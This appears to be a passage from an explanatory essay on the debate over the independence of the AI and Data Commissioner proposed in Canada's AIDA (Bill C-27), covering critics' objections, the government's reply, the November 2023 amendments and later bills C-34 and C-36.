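The privacy statute supports the company's argument. It expressly made breaching an order of the Privacy Commissioner an offence, with a maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. Samir Chhabra, an ISED official, told a parliamentary committee that directly disobeying an order was an example of an "egregious offence" under that statute, according to openparliament.ca. The drafters of Bill C-27 clearly knew how to create such an offence. The Minister's proposed amendments of November 2023 would not have added such an offence to AIDA, since section 30 is unchanged in the version that Austin and colleagues compiled.

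Cabinet could have filled the gap by making a breach of section 19 a violation under the penalty regulations. Until it did, the most reliable response to a breach would have been to file the order in the Federal Court.

The gap mattered most for cessation orders, because the Commissioner could have made one against a company that had met all its duties under sections 6 to 12. If that company had kept supplying the certificate-checking system, prosecutors would have had no underlying breach to charge. But if an unqualified crane operator had then seriously injured someone, prosecutors could have used the order's warning of the danger as evidence of knowledge or recklessness under paragraph 39(a).

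## Why was the Commissioner's dependence on the Minister disputed, and what became of the proposal?

The main objection to section 33 was that the minister who promoted Canada's AI industry would also have controlled the official who policed it. Scassa pointed out that the Minister and the Commissioner would have worked in the department responsible for supporting innovation and economic development.

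Under the 2022 text, the Minister could have revoked the Commissioner's delegation or designated a different official without giving reasons. The Minister could have done this, for example, if the Commissioner wanted to order the hiring company to withdraw its software just after the Minister had given the company a grant and praised it as a Canadian success.

Open interference of this kind might have been rare, because it could have become a scandal. But a Commissioner whose next job depended on the department might have avoided making the order. The Dais, a Toronto think tank, and a McGill University research centre warned in their *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) that the Commissioner might respond to "the needs and interests of the Minister" and find it hard to be critical. Their prediction rests on incentives that the 2022 text did little to offset,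 and nobody can check it because the office never existed.

In *Planned Obsolescence*, a report for the University of Ottawa's technology law clinic CIPPIC, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) based a similar argument on guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments to keep regulators at arm's length and not to give them competing goals. According to Liauw and Krishnamurthy, independence matters even more where the government has a stake in the industry, and ISED's mandate included attracting investment and increasing Canada's share of global trade. They also argued that the AI commissioner should be independent because many other federal commissioners are, but this argument is weaker because some are not.

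One of Scassa's two further objections was that the Minister would have both made and enforced the rules. For example, the Minister would have decided by regulation which records the hiring company had to keep, and then decided whether it had kept them. If enforcing a rule became awkward, the Minister could have changed it.

Scassa's other objection was more about competence than conflict of interest. Regulators in finance and privacy have set up "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision and the regulator learns from the results. She argued that such methods often depend on having a regulatory body, which AIDA did not create. A well-staffed branch of ISED could perhaps have run a sandbox too, but the 2022 text did not guarantee the Commissioner any staff.

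### Criticism in committee

Erica Ifill, who had written about the bill in the *Globe and Mail*, told the House of Commons industry committee that the Commissioner could not make "independent public-facing decisions" and that the Commissioner's enforcement powers would "depend on the minister's discretion" (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). This lack of independence was a separate problem from the conflict of interest, because it would have arisen even under a minister with no interest in promoting AI.

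The objection came from within Parliament as well as from civil society. Brad Vis, a Conservative MP, worried about a conflict between economic development and protecting citizens from harm, and asked a panel of witnesses whether the Commissioner should report directly to Parliament, according to openparliament.ca. He also said the committee had heard that the federal government lacked the expertise to regulate AI at all. An independent office would not have solved that problem by itself, because it would have needed to hire the same scarce specialists.

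Rachel Curran of Meta, the owner of Facebook, called reporting to Parliament "a great idea" in testimony published on openparliament.ca. Meta's support is more surprising than that of a digital rights group, since the company would have been an obvious target for AIDA's rules. But a large company may want an independent regulator because a minister can press an enforcer to pursue an unpopular company as well as to spare a favoured one.

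### The proposed remedies

Critics agreed more on the problem than on the solution. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (2022), Tessono, Stevens and colleagues wanted the Commissioner to be an independent agent of Parliament and an independent tribunal to administer penalties. The tribunal would have separated the power to investigate companies from the power to penalize them. Making the Commissioner an agent of Parliament would not have done this by itself.

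Liauw and Krishnamurthy asked for an independent regulator to administer and enforce AIDA, and gave the Privacy Commissioner as their model.

The Dais also preferred a parliamentary appointment but would have accepted one by cabinet. Either way, it wanted the government to keep making policy through laws and regulations while a separate office enforced them. It also wanted that office to have enough money and technical staff, a complaint process, and the power to audit before anything had gone wrong. Its submission drew on an October 2023 roundtable with over 30 participants, one of whom called the lack of independence "the most glaring travesty" of the bill.

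Some participants wanted to give the role to the existing Privacy Commissioner, who already had investigators and legal protection from dismissal. That would have been quicker than building a new agency. However, AIDA also covered physical injury, property damage and discrimination, so an office that specialized in personal data would have had to learn to assess unfamiliar systems, such as software that checks crane operators' certificates.

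Scassa went furthest, recommending that the government scrap AIDA and hold a proper consultation on AI regulation first. That would have removed the faulty office but left Canada without an AI law for longer. She told Hemmadi (2023), in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work—or a do-over*, that there was "no prize" for having the earliest law.

### The government's reply

A senior government official, whom Hemmadi did not name, replied that not all regulators are agents of Parliament, citing the commissioners of competition and patents, who both have links to ISED. The official said AIDA tied the new Commissioner to the department to keep the enforcer close to the continuing policy work on AI. The Dais reports that ISED similarly argued that those who made policy and those who administered it needed to work closely together because AI was changing quickly.

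There was a serious argument for keeping the Commissioner inside the Minister's department, ISED. AIDA left most of its detail to regulations, and the first audits would probably have exposed mistakes in them. If the Commissioner had found that companies were passing a badly designed bias test, colleagues in the department could have started rewriting the regulation at once. A separate agency might have had to persuade a department with different priorities. ISED could also have lent the Commissioner staff, whereas a new agency would have had to recruit its own. The Minister would also have had to answer in the House of Commons for how the Commissioner enforced the law.

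But these advantages did not require the Minister to control individual cases. As the official's example shows, the Commissioner could have worked in the same building as the policy staff and shared findings with them every week, while holding powers that the Minister could not withdraw.

### The comparison with the Commissioner of Competition

The Commissioner of Competition heads the Competition Bureau, which is part of ISED and investigates matters such as price-fixing and harmful mergers. The Dais lists the post as a cabinet appointment, which requires the responsible minister to recommend a candidate after an open selection process. By contrast, the Minister alone could have chosen the AI and Data Commissioner.

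The difference in powers is greater. The Competition Act makes the Commissioner of Competition responsible for administering and enforcing it. The Commissioner can start an inquiry, ask a court to order a company to produce records, and bring a case before the Competition Tribunal. Because these powers come from the Act, a minister doesn't have to delegate them and can't take them back without changing the law.

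However, the Commissioner of Competition is not fully independent. The Minister can direct the Commissioner to open an inquiry, and the Act does not guarantee a fixed term. The official was therefore right that an enforcer can work within ISED's portfolio without being an agent of Parliament, but the example does not support making the enforcer's powers depend on the Minister's choice.

The Commissioner of Patents is a less useful comparison because that official's main job is to examine and grant patents, not to investigate companies that may be causing harm. The Patent Act does place that official under the Minister's direction, which helps the government's case. The closest match in the Dais' list is the minister-appointed director responsible for the Investment Canada Act, the law on reviewing foreign investments.

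The table compares the 2022 text with the amendments the Minister proposed in November 2023 and with two existing offices. The Privacy Commissioner's column includes the powers that Bill C-27's privacy statute would have added.

| | AI and Data Commissioner, 2022 text | AI and Data Commissioner, November 2023 amendments | Commissioner of Competition | Privacy Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | The Minister | The Minister | Cabinet | Cabinet, with the approval of both houses of Parliament |
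| Source of investigative powers | Delegation by the Minister | AIDA itself | The Competition Act | Privacy legislation |
| Who can order a company to change its conduct | The Minister, or the Commissioner under delegation | The Minister, unless the Minister delegates the power | The Competition Tribunal or a court | The Privacy Commissioner |
| Regular reporting | None required | Yearly report on a public website | Yearly report to the Minister, who tables it in Parliament | Yearly report to Parliament |

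### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023, Champagne sent the industry committee the text of his proposed amendments to AIDA. In a guide attached to his letter, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged that many stakeholders thought AIDA gave the Minister too many powers and the Commissioner no clear role. It also acknowledged concerns about a conflict between enforcement and its own economic priorities.

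The amendments would have written the Commissioner's investigative powers into AIDA, so that they no longer depended on delegation. The Commissioner could have demanded a company's accountability framework, a new document setting out who was responsible for its AI systems and how it managed their risks. The Commissioner could also have demanded the company's assessment of whether a system was high-impact, and would have had to say in writing, with reasons, whether it was right. If the hiring company had wrongly classified its software as low-risk, it would have learned early that the Commissioner disagreed.

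Audits would have changed even more. The Commissioner could have acted before a company broke a rule, given reasonable grounds to believe it was likely to, and could have conducted the audit directly. This partly answered the Dais' concern that companies would choose and pay their own auditors, although the Commissioner could still have ordered that kind of audit.

During an audit, the Commissioner could have entered any place except a home, used the computers there, copied data and tested the AI system. In the hiring company's case, the Commissioner could have run thousands of made-up applications through the software and examined how it scored them. The Commissioner could also have delegated this work to other ISED employees.

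The Minister could have asked the Commissioner to audit a particular company. The Commissioner would have had to agree if there were reasonable grounds, and otherwise refuse and give the Minister written reasons. On this point, the amended AIDA would have protected its Commissioner better than the Competition Act protects the Commissioner of Competition, whom the Minister can direct to open an inquiry. The amendments also gave the Minister no power to forbid an audit.

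The amendments would also have allowed the Canadian Human Rights Commission, the Privacy Commissioner and several other federal bodies to pass relevant information to the Commissioner, which the 2022 text did not provide for. The Commissioner would have had to publish a report on how AIDA was being enforced before 1 July each year. Critics had asked for accountability to Parliament, but the amendments did not require anyone to table the report there.

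These changes largely met Ifill's objection about investigations. They did much less to address the conflict of interest, because the Minister would have kept the powers to order corrective measures, stop a dangerous system and publish a company's contraventions. The Commissioner could have audited the software of the hiring company with the grant and proved it faulty, but the Minister would still have decided whether the company had to fix or withdraw it. A critical audit report would at least have made it harder for the Minister to do nothing.

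The Minister would still have designated the Commissioner, who would have had no fixed term. The version that Austin and colleagues compiled also includes a new subsection 33(4), under which the Minister would have exercised all the Commissioner's powers if the post was vacant. A minister who did not want an independent investigator could therefore have left the post empty. ISED said it wanted the Commissioner to "carry out key statutory functions independently" within the department, but the amendments would have achieved that only if the Minister had appointed someone and not interfered with their work.

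Curran, who wanted the Commissioner to report to Parliament, objected to a new power in the amendments, which treated remote access to a company's computers as a form of entry. She said this would let the Commissioner access user data and called the power "unprecedented in liberal democracies".

That was probably an overstatement. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI law had already proposed giving regulators remote access to the data that companies used to train and test high-risk systems. The Canadian amendment also limited the Commissioner, who needed reasonable grounds for the audit, could not enter a non-public system without the knowledge of the person in charge, and could stay only as long as the audit required. But the amendment did not require that person's consent or a warrant, and it allowed demands for personal information, so Curran had reason to ask for stronger safeguards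 for users' messages and photographs.

### What became of the proposal

Bill C-27 and its proposed amendments died when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025. On 15 June 2026, a new government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the federal private-sector privacy regime but does not revive AIDA (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*). The bill would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission, a change that former British Columbia privacy commissioner David Loukidelis discussed in Law Bytes' *Episode 275*. The digital rights group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign letter to MPs, that a single member of this cabinet-appointed commission would enforce privacy law. The commission would report to the AI minister, whose job includes attracting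 investment, so the old objection to AIDA now applies to privacy enforcement as well.

Bill C-34, also from June 2026, would create the commission and require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). Its scope is much narrower than AIDA's. By 1 December 2026, C-34 had reached committee hearings, where the law professor Michael Geist testified that it left 50 key decisions for later, 31 of them to a commission that did not yet exist (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). C-36 was still before Parliament in late October, when Geist included privacy reform among the digital bills under debate (*The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, 2026).
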